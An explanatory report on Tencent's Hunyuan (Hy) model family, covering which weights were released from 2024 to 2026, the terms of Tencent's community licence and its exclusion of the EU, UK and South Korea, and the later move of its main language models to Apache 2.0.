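# Tencent's Hunyuan models: which weights were released, on what licence terms, and why

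## What Tencent released, and under which licence

Hunyuan is a family of AI models from Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat. The models generate text, images, video and 3D objects. Tencent has called the family Hy since 2026. An in-house group, the Tencent Hy Team, develops the models. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, spoke about the work in the company's April 2026 announcement of Hy3 preview.

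Tencent has let anyone download many of these models since May 2024, but the licence terms have varied. It released its November 2024 large language model under its own licence, which excluded users in the European Union. Later versions of that licence also excluded users in the United Kingdom and South Korea. In July 2026 Tencent put its main language model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, changes and redistribution everywhere.

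### Weights, licences and parameters

A model's weights are the many numbers adjusted during training to improve its answers. Anyone who has the weight files can run the model on their own machines, train it further and pass it on without contacting the company that trained it. When a model is available only through a website or a paid programming interface (an API), the owner can filter requests, change the price or withdraw the service.

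With the weights of Hy4 flash, one of Tencent's recent models, a user can run it on a desktop computer without an account or a connection to Tencent. According to TechNode's *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release* (2026), the company published compressed copies of the model in November 2026, the smallest about 126 GiB, compared with roughly 410 GiB for the original. Tencent measured about 17 tokens (pieces of text) a second on a Mac mini with 64 GB of memory. The model does not fit in that memory, so the software reads parts of it from the disk as it runs, which is slow by the standards of a data centre.

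A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence permits. Open source is a stricter label from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids licences from discriminating against groups of people or fields of use, so a licence that excludes the inhabitants of 27 countries does not meet it. ScanCode, a catalogue of software licences, accordingly lists Tencent's licence for its image model HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent, 2025) as "source-available".

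Tencent uses "open source" more loosely. Its model card *Hunyuan Large* (the page that accompanies the download) described the company's November 2024 language model as the largest open-source model of its architecture in the industry, but McKay noted in *Tencent Unveils Hunyuan-Large, an Open-Source MoE Model that Outperforms Llama* that the licence did not permit use within the European Union. When Tencent (2024) released a 3D model under a licence with "non-commercial" in its title, it said it was pleased to support the open source community. On 4 November 2026, Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 as one of the world's leading open-source models before releasing the weights, which it promised for "the coming days".

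Studying a model properly may require its training data, which even a permissive licence on the weights does not provide. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* (2026) entry covers Hunyuan-7B, a small text model from 2025. Its compilers found the weights and training code online, but no paper and no datasheet describing the training data.

A licence states who may use a model, where and for what. It cannot stop someone who has downloaded the model from running it, but anyone who ignores the licence does so without the owner's permission, which matters once they have a customer, an employer or a court to answer to. Arunderan, who lived in the European Union, raised the problem in *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for users of ComfyUI, a popular program for making images and video. ComfyUI offered Tencent's video model by default, but Arunderan had seen that the licence excluded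 the EU, and asked whether videos made there could go on YouTube or be sold, or whether to "keep my hands away".

The largest Hunyuan models have hundreds of billions of parameters, or individual weights. Most of these models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into blocks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few. According to Tencent's *Hy4-preview* model card, 77 of the model's 78 layers contain 256 selectable experts plus one that is always on. In each of those layers, each token passes through the always-on expert and eight of the 256, so only 49 billion of the model's 770 billion parameters are active at any one step.

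Total parameters determine how much storage the model needs, while active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes. In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, Willison (2026) gave the download size as 1.56 terabytes, compared with 598 gigabytes for Hy3, or about two bytes per parameter for each. Few individuals have the hardware to run either model in its original form. Tencent recommends eight data-centre processors with large memories for the preview of Hy3, the smaller model.

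### The releases

The table starts in November 2024 and gives the date Tencent published each model's weights, which is not always the launch date. Sizes are in billions of parameters, with the total first and the active parameters in brackets. "Community" means the Tencent Hunyuan Community License Agreement, the company's custom licence, which has a separate version for each model. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

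| Date | Model | Type | Size | Licence | Excluded places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Nov 2024 | Hunyuan-Large | Text | 389 (52) | Community | EU |
| 5 Nov 2024 | Hunyuan3D-1.0 | 3D | — | Non-commercial | — |
| 3 Dec 2024 | HunyuanVideo | Video | — | Community | EU, UK, South Korea |
| 21 Jan 2025 | Hunyuan3D 2.0 | 3D | — | Community | EU, UK, South Korea |
| 13 Jun 2025 | Hunyuan3D 2.1 | 3D | — | Community | EU, UK, South Korea |
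| Jun 2025 | Hunyuan-A13B | Text | — (13) | — | — |
| Mid-2025 | Hunyuan 0.5B, 1.8B, 4B, 7B | Text | 0.5 to 7 (all) | Community (7B) | — |
| 28 Sep 2025 | HunyuanImage 3.0 | Image | — | Community | EU, UK, South Korea |
| 23 Apr 2026 | Hy3 preview | Text | 295 (21) | Tencent Hy Community | EU at least |
| May 2026 | Hy-MT2 | Translation | — | — | — |
| 6 Jul 2026 | Hy3 | Text | 295 (21) | Apache 2.0 | None |
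| 28 Aug 2026 | Hy4 preview | Text | 770 (49) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| 18 Nov 2026 | Hy4 flash | Text, image input | 224 (12) | "Tencent Hy License" | — |
| 20 Nov 2026 | Hy4 | Text, image and video input | 770 (49) | Apache 2.0 | None |

Tencent published the weights of a text-to-image model, Hunyuan-DiT, in May 2024. Tencent Cloud Developer's *Overview of Tencent Hunyuan Large and 3D Generation Model Open‑Source Release* gives 5 November 2024 as the release date of both the language model and the 3D model, with downloads on GitHub and Hugging Face. The two models had different licences. The 3D model's licence file, which appears in Tencent's *Update LICENSE.txt*, names the Tencent Hunyuan Non-Commercial License Agreement and has a section of "additional non-commercial terms".

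Four weeks later, in the HunyuanVideo licence dated 3 December 2024, Tencent added the United Kingdom and South Korea to the excluded territory, which already covered the European Union. Tencent (2025) also released HunyuanCustom, a later video model, under the community licence. The licences for Hunyuan3D 2.0 (Tencent, 2025) and Hunyuan3D 2.1 (Tencent, 2025) open with the same three exclusions. The HunyuanImage 3.0 licence has them too, and one of its definitions still refers to "Tencent Hunyuan Image 2.1", presumably left over from the previous version. Tencent seems to have used a template and changed the name and date for each model.

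Sources disagree about which licence covers Tencent's small text models from mid-2025. Tencent describes a series of four, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All are dense, meaning that every parameter is active for every token, and their training approach is similar to that of Hunyuan-A13B, a mixture-of-experts model from June with 13 billion active parameters. Some press reports said the small models were under Apache 2.0, but the European Open Source AI Index lists the 7B model under Tencent's community licence. The index is better evidence because it links to the licence in Tencent's own code repository. If the community licence covers the whole series, Tencent moved to Apache 2.0 a year later than those reports imply.

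The change is clearest in Hy3, which Tencent released twice. Tencent's *Hy3 preview* model card places the April version under the "Tencent Hy Community License Agreement", apparently the old licence with the family's new name. The July version has the same number of parameters, but Tencent (2026) offered it to developers worldwide under the Apache 2.0 licence, which it called "commercially friendly". VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* described this as a reversal that removed earlier geographical restrictions. On the discussion page of Tencent's *Hy3*, a user in the European Union thanked the company for "removing the EU license blocks". Another user, when asked what the old terms had been, gave the licence of HY-MT1.5-7B, an earlier Tencent translation model, as an example.

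Tencent then released Hy4 preview and Hy4 under Apache 2.0, but apparently not Hy4 flash. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) gives that model's terms as the "Tencent Hy License", a name close to that of the licence on Hy3 preview. A news report is weaker evidence than a licence file, and TechNode may have shortened or confused the name. If the report is right, Tencent kept the Hy4 model that fits on a desktop computer under its own terms in the same week that it released the flagship under a permissive licence. In that case, the July 2026 change was a decision about particular models rather than a new rule for the family.

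The table lists no image, video or 3D models under Apache 2.0, only language models. The notice that Tencent (2025) attached to Hunyuan3D 2.0 still named the community licence in August 2026, a month after Hy3 switched licences, so the switch did not automatically apply to older releases. The HunyuanImage 3.0 licence contained three exclusions in April 2026, and it covers both the original model and a later "Instruct" version.

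### What stayed closed, and how quickly the rest came out

The table lists no text model of comparable size in the more than seventeen months between Hunyuan-Large and Hy3 preview. During that period, Tencent released the weights of media models and of language models small enough for modest hardware. In December 2025 it announced Hunyuan 2.0, a new generation of its main model, which it made available in its own products and through its paid interface but not as downloadable weights. Four months later it released the weights of the next generation, Hy3 preview, which it described as a significant improvement on Hunyuan 2.0 in reasoning, coding and several other respects.

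Tencent still sold access to models after releasing their weights. TechNode's *Tencent open-sources Hy4 preview with 770B parameters and a 1M-token context* (2026) lists an API price of $0.834 per million input tokens and $2.501 per million output tokens, although anyone with enough hardware could run the model without paying Tencent. Tencent did not publish every version of each model. Its releases of Hunyuan-Large, Hy3 preview and Hy4 flash included the base model, which is the version before the training that turns it into an assistant. People who want to train a model for their own purposes usually start from the base model. The card for Hy4 preview lists only the finished assistant and a compressed copy of it.

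Tencent published the weights of Hy3 preview, Hy3 and Hy4 preview on the day of launch, but took longer with the later Hy4 models. Hy4 flash arrived in Tencent's apps on 16 November 2026, and its weights followed two days later. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the flagship Hy4 launched on 4 November and its weights were released on 20 November. In the meantime, developers could use Hy4 preview, which had the same 770 billion parameters and the same licence but could process only text. The finished Hy4 could also interpret images, and its hallucination rate in Tencent's internal tests was 7.2%, down from 12.95% for the preview.

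## What the community licence allows and forbids

Tencent's community licence has nine numbered clauses and a list of forbidden uses. The version for HunyuanImage 3.0, its September 2025 image model, is typical. A person accepts the terms by clicking to agree, or by using, copying, changing or distributing any part of the model, even through another company's website.

Acceptance matters because the law is unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer generates automatically. Tencent grants permission under its "intellectual property or other rights" without specifying which rights it has. If a court found no copyright in the weights, Tencent would probably have to rely on the licence as a contract. It could then enforce the terms more easily against a company that had clicked to agree than against someone who got the files from a friend and never saw the terms.

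### Using and distributing the model

The licence lets people use, copy, distribute and modify the model, and build new models from it, free of charge. It also allows commercial use. The permission applies only in the places the licence calls the Territory, and a licensee cannot transfer it to anyone else.

A start-up that sells an image-making app built on HunyuanImage 3.0 owes Tencent no fee, but it must give its customers a copy of the licence and include Tencent's rules of use in its own terms of service. If it hands over model files instead of running the model on its own servers, it must mark the files it has changed and include a short copyright notice. It may add its own copyright statement to its modifications. Customers who receive the model as part of a finished product do not take on these distribution duties.

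Tencent encourages developers to publish a blog post about using the model and to label their products "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan", but requires neither. Under clause 3(e), anyone who offers a service based on the model must prominently display their full legal name and state that Tencent does not sponsor or endorse the service. The label and the disclaimer can appear side by side, as long as nobody could mistake the label for a sign of partnership.

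### The user threshold

Clause 4 requires a licensee to ask Tencent for a separate licence if the licensee's products and services had more than 100 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Tencent may refuse "in its sole discretion", and the company has no right to use the model until Tencent agrees.

A company with 120 million monthly users would therefore have to ask Tencent for permission, even if most of those users play its games or read its news and never use an AI feature. Users are counted for the month before a model's release, which was August 2025 for HunyuanImage 3.0, released on 28 September 2025. A company that had 90 million users that August and reached 120 million by December could keep using the model without asking, but its users would be counted again for Tencent's next model.

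Meta's licence for its Llama language models has the same kind of limit, set at 700 million users and also counted at release. The company with 120 million users could therefore use Llama without asking Meta. Meta includes the users of a licensee's affiliates in the count, whereas Tencent's licence mentions only the licensee, so a large group could perhaps use Hunyuan through a small subsidiary.

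### Output and other AI models

Output is whatever the model produces, in this case pictures. Tencent claims no rights in it and makes users solely responsible for it, but clause 5(b) forbids anyone to use the model or its Output "to improve any other AI model".

The ban exempts Hunyuan itself and "Model Derivatives". These include modified copies of Hunyuan and any other model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Hunyuan's weights or Output. Tencent's examples include distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and training on synthetic data. The exemption therefore seems to permit some of what the ban forbids.

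Suppose a laboratory generates a million pictures with HunyuanImage 3.0. If it trains a new image generator on them to imitate Hunyuan, the result fits the definition of a Model Derivative, so the laboratory may proceed. The new model then falls under Tencent's licence, with the same territorial limits and forbidden uses. If the laboratory instead uses the pictures to train a detector of AI-made images, the detector does not perform similarly to Hunyuan, so the ban applies. The licence is less clear if the laboratory adds the pictures to the training data of an existing rival such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image. This could count as improving another model, or the improved model could count as a derivative of Hunyuan. A cautious laboratory would ask Tencent or find other data.

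Meta's early Llama licences contained almost the same ban. Meta dropped it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and has since asked developers who distribute a model trained on Llama's output to begin the model's name with "Llama". Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025), a file that accompanies the image model HunyuanImage 2.1, shows that Tencent included the stricter rule in its HunyuanVideo licence more than four months after Meta's change.

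### Liability and termination

Tencent offers the model "as is", promises no support and excludes liability as far as the law allows. Those terms are ordinary, and Apache 2.0 has similar ones. The community licence also obliges licensees to defend Tencent against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model, and to cover the cost. The licence sets no upper limit on that cost, so this clause could cost a small developer more than any other.

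A licensee loses the licence on the day they sue anyone claiming that the model or its Output infringes their rights. For example, an illustrator who uses HunyuanImage 3.0 would lose the licence by suing another user over a generated picture that copies the illustrator's work. Under Apache 2.0, only a patent suit has a similar effect, and the licensee loses only the patent licence.

Tencent may also terminate the licence for any breach, and the text provides no notice period or chance to remedy the breach. The licensee must then delete the "Tencent Hunyuan Works", a term that includes modified models. A company may therefore have to delete a customised version that it owns under clause 6. Hong Kong law governs the agreement, and only Hong Kong courts may hear disputes about it.

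### Changes between versions

Tencent was using the licence's name before it released the language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. By the middle of that year, the download page for its image model *HunyuanDiT* was already labelled "tencent-hunyuan-community". Versions of the licence differ mainly in the places they exclude, the user threshold, the duty to name the provider and the identity of the licensor.

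| Version | Date | User threshold | Duty to name the real provider | Licensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | Dec 2024 | 100 million | No | THL A29 Limited |
| Hunyuan3D 2.0 | Jan 2025 | 1 million | No | THL A29 Limited |
| Hunyuan3D 2.1 | Jun 2025 | 1 million | Yes | THL Q Limited, then unnamed Tencent companies |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Sep 2025 | 100 million | Yes | Unnamed Tencent companies |

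The lower limit for 3D models affects many more businesses. A moderately successful game studio might want a tool for making 3D objects, and could reach one million monthly users. In the Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence, Tencent invited companies above the limit to apply by email with their name, line of business and intended use. For version 2.1, it also asked how they planned to modify the model. Tencent gave no reason for the lower limit in either licence. One guess is that it wanted to sell its 3D tools to such studios.

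Tencent corrected the licensor's name in *Update LICENSE*, an edit to the Hunyuan3D 2.1 licence that replaced THL Q Limited with whichever Tencent companies own the relevant rights. Tencent also explained there that THL A29 Limited, the licensor in earlier versions, was no longer a registered company, and told users to read all older copies as if they contained the new wording. It is doubtful that a later file can alter an earlier agreement in this way, but few licensees would object, since their permission would otherwise come from a company that no longer exists.

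### The Acceptable Use Policy

The Acceptable Use Policy, the list of forbidden uses at the end of the licence, has 20 items. Tencent reserves the right to update it, but the HunyuanImage 3.0 version is still dated 5 November 2024, the day Tencent released Hunyuan-Large. The items are the same in the licences for Hunyuan3D 2.0, Hunyuan3D 2.1 and HunyuanImage 3.0.

The largest group of prohibited uses concerns harm to people. Tencent forbids using the model to harm oneself or others, exploit minors, harass or defame, support terrorism, discriminate, expose personal information to hurt someone, or manipulate people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Another group concerns deception: election falsehoods, fake reviews, impersonation, and publishing machine-made content without a conspicuous label. Two items on computer security bar malware and attempts to get round Tencent's safeguards.

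Some of the remaining items are very broad. Users must stay within the Territory and obey every applicable law. They must not use the model in a way that "violates or disrespects the social ethics and moral standards of other countries", though Tencent does not specify which countries or whose standards. The licence also forbids use "for military purposes", high-stakes automated decisions in fields such as policing, credit, housing and medicine, and "the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession".

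Tencent's items on unlicensed professions, fake reviews and impersonation match items in Meta's policy for Llama almost word for word. Meta also bans military use, malware, terrorism and the exploitation of children. Tencent is stricter on labelling. It requires users to put a visible label on any output they make public, while Meta forbids them to present Llama's output as human work. Meta's list has no counterpart to Tencent's item on other countries' moral standards.

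Several of the policy's rules can apply to medical uses. Someone who uses a Hunyuan model to write a general article about diabetes is probably not practising medicine, but must label the article as machine-made before posting it. Someone without a medical licence who uses the model to diagnose individual patients and recommend drugs would in many countries be breaking the law as well as the policy. A qualified doctor would not break the rule on unlicensed practice, but would break the rule on automated decisions by letting the model choose a patient's treatment. Reading the model's suggestions and then deciding would probably not break that rule. The line between giving medical information and practising medicine depends on local law, and Tencent does not define it.

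### The dispute over "open source"

Tencent uses "open source" loosely even in its legal notices. In the notice for HunyuanImage 2.1, it lists HunyuanVideo under a heading that begins "Open Source Software", directly above the text of the community licence.

Like the territorial limit, the user threshold and the bans on military work and on improving other AI models conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition. The threshold discriminates between groups of users, and the bans discriminate between fields of use. The definition has no exception for harmful uses. It was written for software, but in October 2024 the Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. The licence conflicts with that definition too, because a company with 120 million users has to ask for permission.

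ScanCode's label for the HunyuanImage 3.0 licence, "source-available", is looser. The *LicenseDB overview* applies it to works whose source people can see, and sometimes modify, under terms that need not meet the criteria for open source. nexB, which maintains the catalogue, cautions that its categories are not legally precise. The European Open Source AI Index records separately whether a developer has released the data, weights, code, documentation and so on, rather than giving a single verdict. Its entry for Hunyuan-7B classes the licence as "custom".

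The sharpest criticism came from CyborgPaloma, a user of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In *License...?*, CyborgPaloma called the licence for HunyuanImage 2.1 "predatory" and advised others to avoid the model even for casual use. CyborgPaloma saw little point in a model that nobody could use to improve other models when Qwen-Image was completely open, and objected that Tencent required labels on AI-generated content without explaining how to apply them. The main complaint was that people who use the model agree to terms so vague that Tencent could later find a breach in almost anything. CyborgPaloma, who relies on AI as a disability aid, was unwilling to expose other people to that risk.

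The complaint partly overstates the text, since CyborgPaloma took the item on unlicensed professions to cover "everything ever", when it concerns only people who practise without the required authority. The worry about vagueness is better founded, because Tencent may terminate for any breach and "moral standards of other countries" could cover a great deal. Another user, Wenaka, replied that the wording was ambiguous but that the terms were mainly a disclaimer of the vendor's responsibility for what users generate. CyborgPaloma correctly answered that ordinary open-source licences such as MIT already disclaim all liability in a few lines, so the list of forbidden uses must have some further purpose.

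The list of forbidden uses is probably meant to deter misuse, at least by companies with something to lose, and Tencent can point to it when someone misuses the model. The user threshold and the ban on improving other models also serve a commercial purpose, since they prevent a large rival from putting Tencent's work into its own products, or training its own models on it, without paying. This justification is stronger for the limit of 100 million users, which affects only very large companies, than for the limit of 1 million on 3D models. It is weaker where a competitor offers a similar model without such conditions, because a rival can use that one instead.

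Tencent is not publicly known to have sued anyone under the licence or terminated anyone's permission, so how a Hong Kong court would read the vaguer clauses is unknown. Arunderan, the forum user in the European Union who asked about HunyuanVideo, had heard a rumour that a video creator took down a clip because of the licence. Even if the rumour is true, it describes a user's caution rather than an action by Tencent.

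## Why the EU, the UK and South Korea were excluded, and why that ended

### The Territory clause

Tencent's community licence gives permission only within a defined Territory. In the HunyuanVideo licence of December 2024, which Tencent (2025) reprinted in the notice for a later video model, the Territory is the world except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Clause 5(c) forbids licensees to use, copy, modify, distribute or display the model or its Output outside the Territory. Under the licence, any such use is "unlicensed and unauthorized".

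The exclusion depends on where the model is used. The clause does not mention residence or nationality, although *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*, a news item about the release, described the model as available to developers who live outside the three excluded places. A Spaniard may run HunyuanVideo on a trip to Tokyo, but nobody may run it in Madrid, including visitors from Japan. People may also use it in Norway, which is not in the EU.

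At first, the licence excluded only the EU, according to the Hunyuan-Large clause that users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, quoted in November 2024.

The licence text therefore gives a film-maker in Berlin no permission to run HunyuanVideo or publish the results there, which answers the question Arunderan asked on the ComfyUI forum. Renting a server in Canada would probably not help, because the film-maker would still be using the model from Berlin.

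It is less clear what Tencent could do about it. The licence opens with a statement that it does not apply in the EU, so it is an odd basis for suing someone there. Tencent would probably have to show that the film-maker infringed some right in the weights under German law. Hacker News users mentioned the EU's database right, which protects collections of data, but the EU generally reserves that right for makers based in the Union. Tencent's claim to the finished clip is weaker still, because Tencent disclaims all rights in Output. The film-maker is more likely to have trouble with a broadcaster that wants written assurance that every tool was properly licensed.

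A studio in Toronto may run HunyuanVideo and sell the videos it makes. If it posts one on YouTube and someone in Paris watches it, the studio has arguably displayed Output outside the Territory. The clause has no exception for finished videos or worldwide websites, so to comply strictly, the studio would have to block viewers in 29 countries. Selling the video to a French broadcaster would be a clearer breach, because the studio would have chosen to distribute it in France.

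Only the studio has accepted the licence, so Tencent could terminate the studio's permission and require it to delete the model, but the viewer in Paris has breached nothing. This is true even though Tencent claims no rights in the video, because a company can agree by contract not to show its own work in a certain place.

### The EU AI Act

Tencent has given no known public explanation for any of the three exclusions, and the licences give no reasons. On Hacker News, users guessed that Tencent wanted to avoid the EU's AI Act or its privacy law, or had trained the model on protected personal data. One user thought companies could not be blamed for avoiding EU "regulations or uncertainty".

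The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must document the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The duties cover models given away free in the course of a commercial activity, so charging nothing would not have exempted Tencent.

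The dates fit this explanation only loosely. The duties began on 2 August 2025, nine months after Tencent released Hunyuan-Large. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's guide to the guidelines, explains that models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Tencent could therefore have offered Hunyuan-Large in the EU for two years and nine months before it had to meet any of the duties.

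Tencent may still have been thinking ahead. The Act had been in force since August 2024, and a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. It was also not yet certain how the Commission would interpret the law. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by another law firm, noted that the Commission had changed its position on several points between its consultation paper and the final guidelines of July 2025.

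The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose providers must test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token: about two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters, and Tencent's technical paper puts its training data at about 7 trillion tokens:

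6 × (52 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fifth of the threshold, so the model would stay below it even if the estimate were too low by a factor of four. Counting all 389 billion parameters would give 1.6 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold, but the model doesn't use the inactive experts to process a given token. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Without such a decision, Tencent would have faced only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. Those duties apply because the estimate is about 20 times the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a rough test for such models.

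Open-source models are exempt from some of those duties, including the documentation and the EU representative, unless they pose a systemic risk. The user threshold alone would have disqualified Tencent's community licence. Freshfields reports that the guidelines rule out licences with restrictions based on the number of users, and Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* gives the same interpretation. Licences that limit use to research or non-commercial purposes do not qualify either. Proportionate safety restrictions are allowed, so parts of Tencent's Acceptable Use Policy might have been permitted.

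Excluding the EU can also shift a developer's duties to someone else. Suppose a company in Toronto builds an app on HunyuanImage 3.0 and sells it in Lisbon. Tencent would normally count as the model's provider. But under the guidelines, if the model's developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the company that brings the model there inside its own product becomes the provider. The Toronto company would then have to give the Commission documentation for a model it did not train, and it would also have broken Tencent's licence.

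The guidelines do not bind the courts, and a licence clause is less certain to be enough when anyone in the EU can download the files directly. The guidelines also appeared eight months after Tencent first excluded the EU, so in 2024 Tencent could at most have hoped for this protection.

The exclusions are harder to explain this way for Hunyuan3D, because the Commission's rough test covers models that generate language, or images or video from text, and does not list 3D objects. Tencent probably just copied them into the Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence from the template.

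### Privacy, copyright and South Korea's AI law

Data protection law matches the list of excluded territories better than the AI Act does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, the UK kept very similar rules after leaving the EU, and South Korea has a strict privacy law and an active regulator. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. A developer that tells people in the EU not to use its model can at least argue that it isn't offering them goods or services.

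But Norway also applies the GDPR, and Tencent did not exclude it. Brazil has a similar law, and in July 2024 its regulator ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, yet Brazil stayed in the Territory. Privacy law also did not change in the four weeks between Hunyuan-Large and HunyuanVideo. The longer list of exclusions may have had more to do with the kind of model, since a video generator can produce recognisable faces, but that would not explain why Tencent kept the list for models that generate 3D objects.

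Differences in copyright law also match the exclusions only partly. The EU allows companies to copy published works for data mining unless the owner objects. The UK's exception covers only non-commercial research, and South Korea has no specific exception. Japan, whose law is unusually permissive toward AI developers, remained in the Territory, but so did the United States, where authors, artists and publishers had brought many of the best-known lawsuits over AI training.

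South Korea's AI Basic Act could not have bound Tencent in 2024. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, three weeks after the date of the HunyuanVideo licence, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires labels on AI-generated content and a local representative for large foreign providers. Tencent's lawyers could still have been following the bill before it passed. The UK has no comparable AI law, so its exclusion needs another explanation.

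In July 2025 Tencent Cloud, Tencent's cloud computing business, promoted its AI services to South Korean companies and named Hunyuan among its technologies, so Tencent was not avoiding customers there. It may have been willing to sell in South Korea only where it could withdraw the service if a regulator objected. Tencent may also have used the exclusion to steer customers towards its paid services, but that reason would have applied equally to Japan and the United States, which were not excluded.

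### What rivals did

Tencent had a recent precedent for its EU exclusion. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". At the Irish privacy regulator's request, Meta had just paused plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The Llama 3.2 licence followed in September, six weeks before Hunyuan-Large. Tencent may well have borrowed the idea of excluding the EU from Meta, since parts of its Acceptable Use Policy closely follow Meta's.

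Tencent's exclusion is much wider than Meta's. Meta refuses permission only for its multimodal models, and only to people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. It still lets Europeans use products that others build on those models. Meta also does not restrict where anyone may show the output, so under its terms the Toronto studio could sell its work in Paris.

| Model | Date | Licence | Excluded places |
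|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (multimodal) | Sep 2024 | Meta's own | EU, for developers only |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | Alibaba's own | None |
| Hunyuan-Large | Nov 2024 | Tencent's own | EU |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | MIT | None |
| Llama 4 | Apr 2025 | Meta's own | EU, for developers only |
| Qwen3 | Apr 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |

DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, are the most useful comparison because they are also Chinese and faced the same foreign laws. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B had the same limit of 100 million monthly users as Tencent's but did not exclude any territory.

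Italy's privacy authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and South Korea's had new downloads of the app suspended the following month. Both cases concerned the personal data that DeepSeek's own service collected, and people in both countries could still download the weights. The law evidently did not force Chinese companies to exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea. Tencent chose to be more cautious than its rivals, and it kept the exclusions for more than a year after those rivals had shown that an unrestricted release was possible.

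### The change to Apache 2.0

Tencent still excluded the EU when it released Hy3 preview on 23 April 2026. The first sign of change came with its translation model, Hy-MT2. By late May, AI-Radar's *Tencent Hy-MT2 Moves to Apache License 2.0* had reported the model's new licence. Old licence files remained beside the new label, so a careful company would have wanted confirmation before relying on the label. If the label reflected a decision about the licence, Tencent began changing its licensing within about a month of releasing Hy3 preview.

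Tencent released the finished Hy3 in July and switched it to Apache 2.0, which removed the territorial limits, the user threshold and the ban on using it to improve other models. The film-maker in Berlin could now use Hy3 to write a script, sell the script and train another model on it.

The EU user thanked Tencent for lifting the block and credited it with "listening to the feedback". VentureBeat reported that people who work with open models widely applauded the change, and wrote that the old limits had held back adoption. The thanks imply that people had complained, but they are not evidence that complaints caused the change.

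Tencent explained the licence only in general terms, saying it reflected the company's "commitment to model openness and a multi-model ecosystem". The same announcement named Cafe24, a South Korean e-commerce company that was to offer Hy3 to its business customers. Under the community licence, Cafe24 would have needed a separate agreement with Tencent to do that in South Korea.

By then the EU duties had applied for eleven months and South Korea's Act for more than five. If Tencent had excluded these places only to avoid their AI laws, it had more reason to do so in July 2026 than in November 2024. It also excluded nobody from Hy4 preview, which it released on 28 August 2026, after the Commission gained the power on 2 August to fine providers of general-purpose models. Tencent may have hurried to release Hy3 before the Commission gained that power, but that would not explain the terms of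 Hy4 preview.

Fear of an unclear law is a better explanation. In 2024 Tencent could not know how much work the Act would require. By mid-2026 it had the guidelines, an official template for the summary of training content and a year's experience of how the rules worked. Changing the licence also reduced the work, because Apache 2.0 has no user threshold or restrictions on use and so meets the licence conditions for the open-source exemption. The old licence would not have met them, even with the EU added back. This may be why Tencent replaced the whole licence instead of deleting a few words from one definition, though it has never said so.

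The exemption may not last as the models grow. With 49 billion active parameters, Hy4 would reach the threshold for systemic risk at about 34 trillion training tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, and if Tencent used as much data for Hy4, it would have to meet the full set of duties whatever the licence.

Privacy and copyright are weaker explanations for the reversal, since neither body of law became much more favourable to AI developers in the meantime. They could still have mattered if Tencent trained Hy3 on more carefully chosen data or decided the risk was worth taking. Competition fits the timing better, because Tencent's rivals had been giving Europeans and South Koreans unrestricted models since early 2025. Tencent most likely adopted the exclusions as a precaution, partly on Meta's example, and dropped them when it was losing users because of them and the legal risk had become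 easier to judge.

### Models that remain restricted

Older models keep the licences they came with. The European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* entry lists version 1.5 of the video model, from November 2025, under the community licence.

Tencent could have privacy and copyright reasons to keep its media models restricted, since a video generator can reproduce a person's face or a film company's character more recognisably than a language model can. It may equally have left the old licences unchanged because nobody had a reason to revise them. All its main image and video models so far predate the change, so the licence on its next large one should help show which explanation is right. For now, the film-maker in Berlin is licensed to use Hy3 but not HunyuanVideo.

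## How Tencent's leaders justified openness

Tencent's researchers wrote in their November 2024 technical paper that they published Hunyuan-Large to help others innovate and build applications. The licence worked against this aim by shutting out developers in the European Union.

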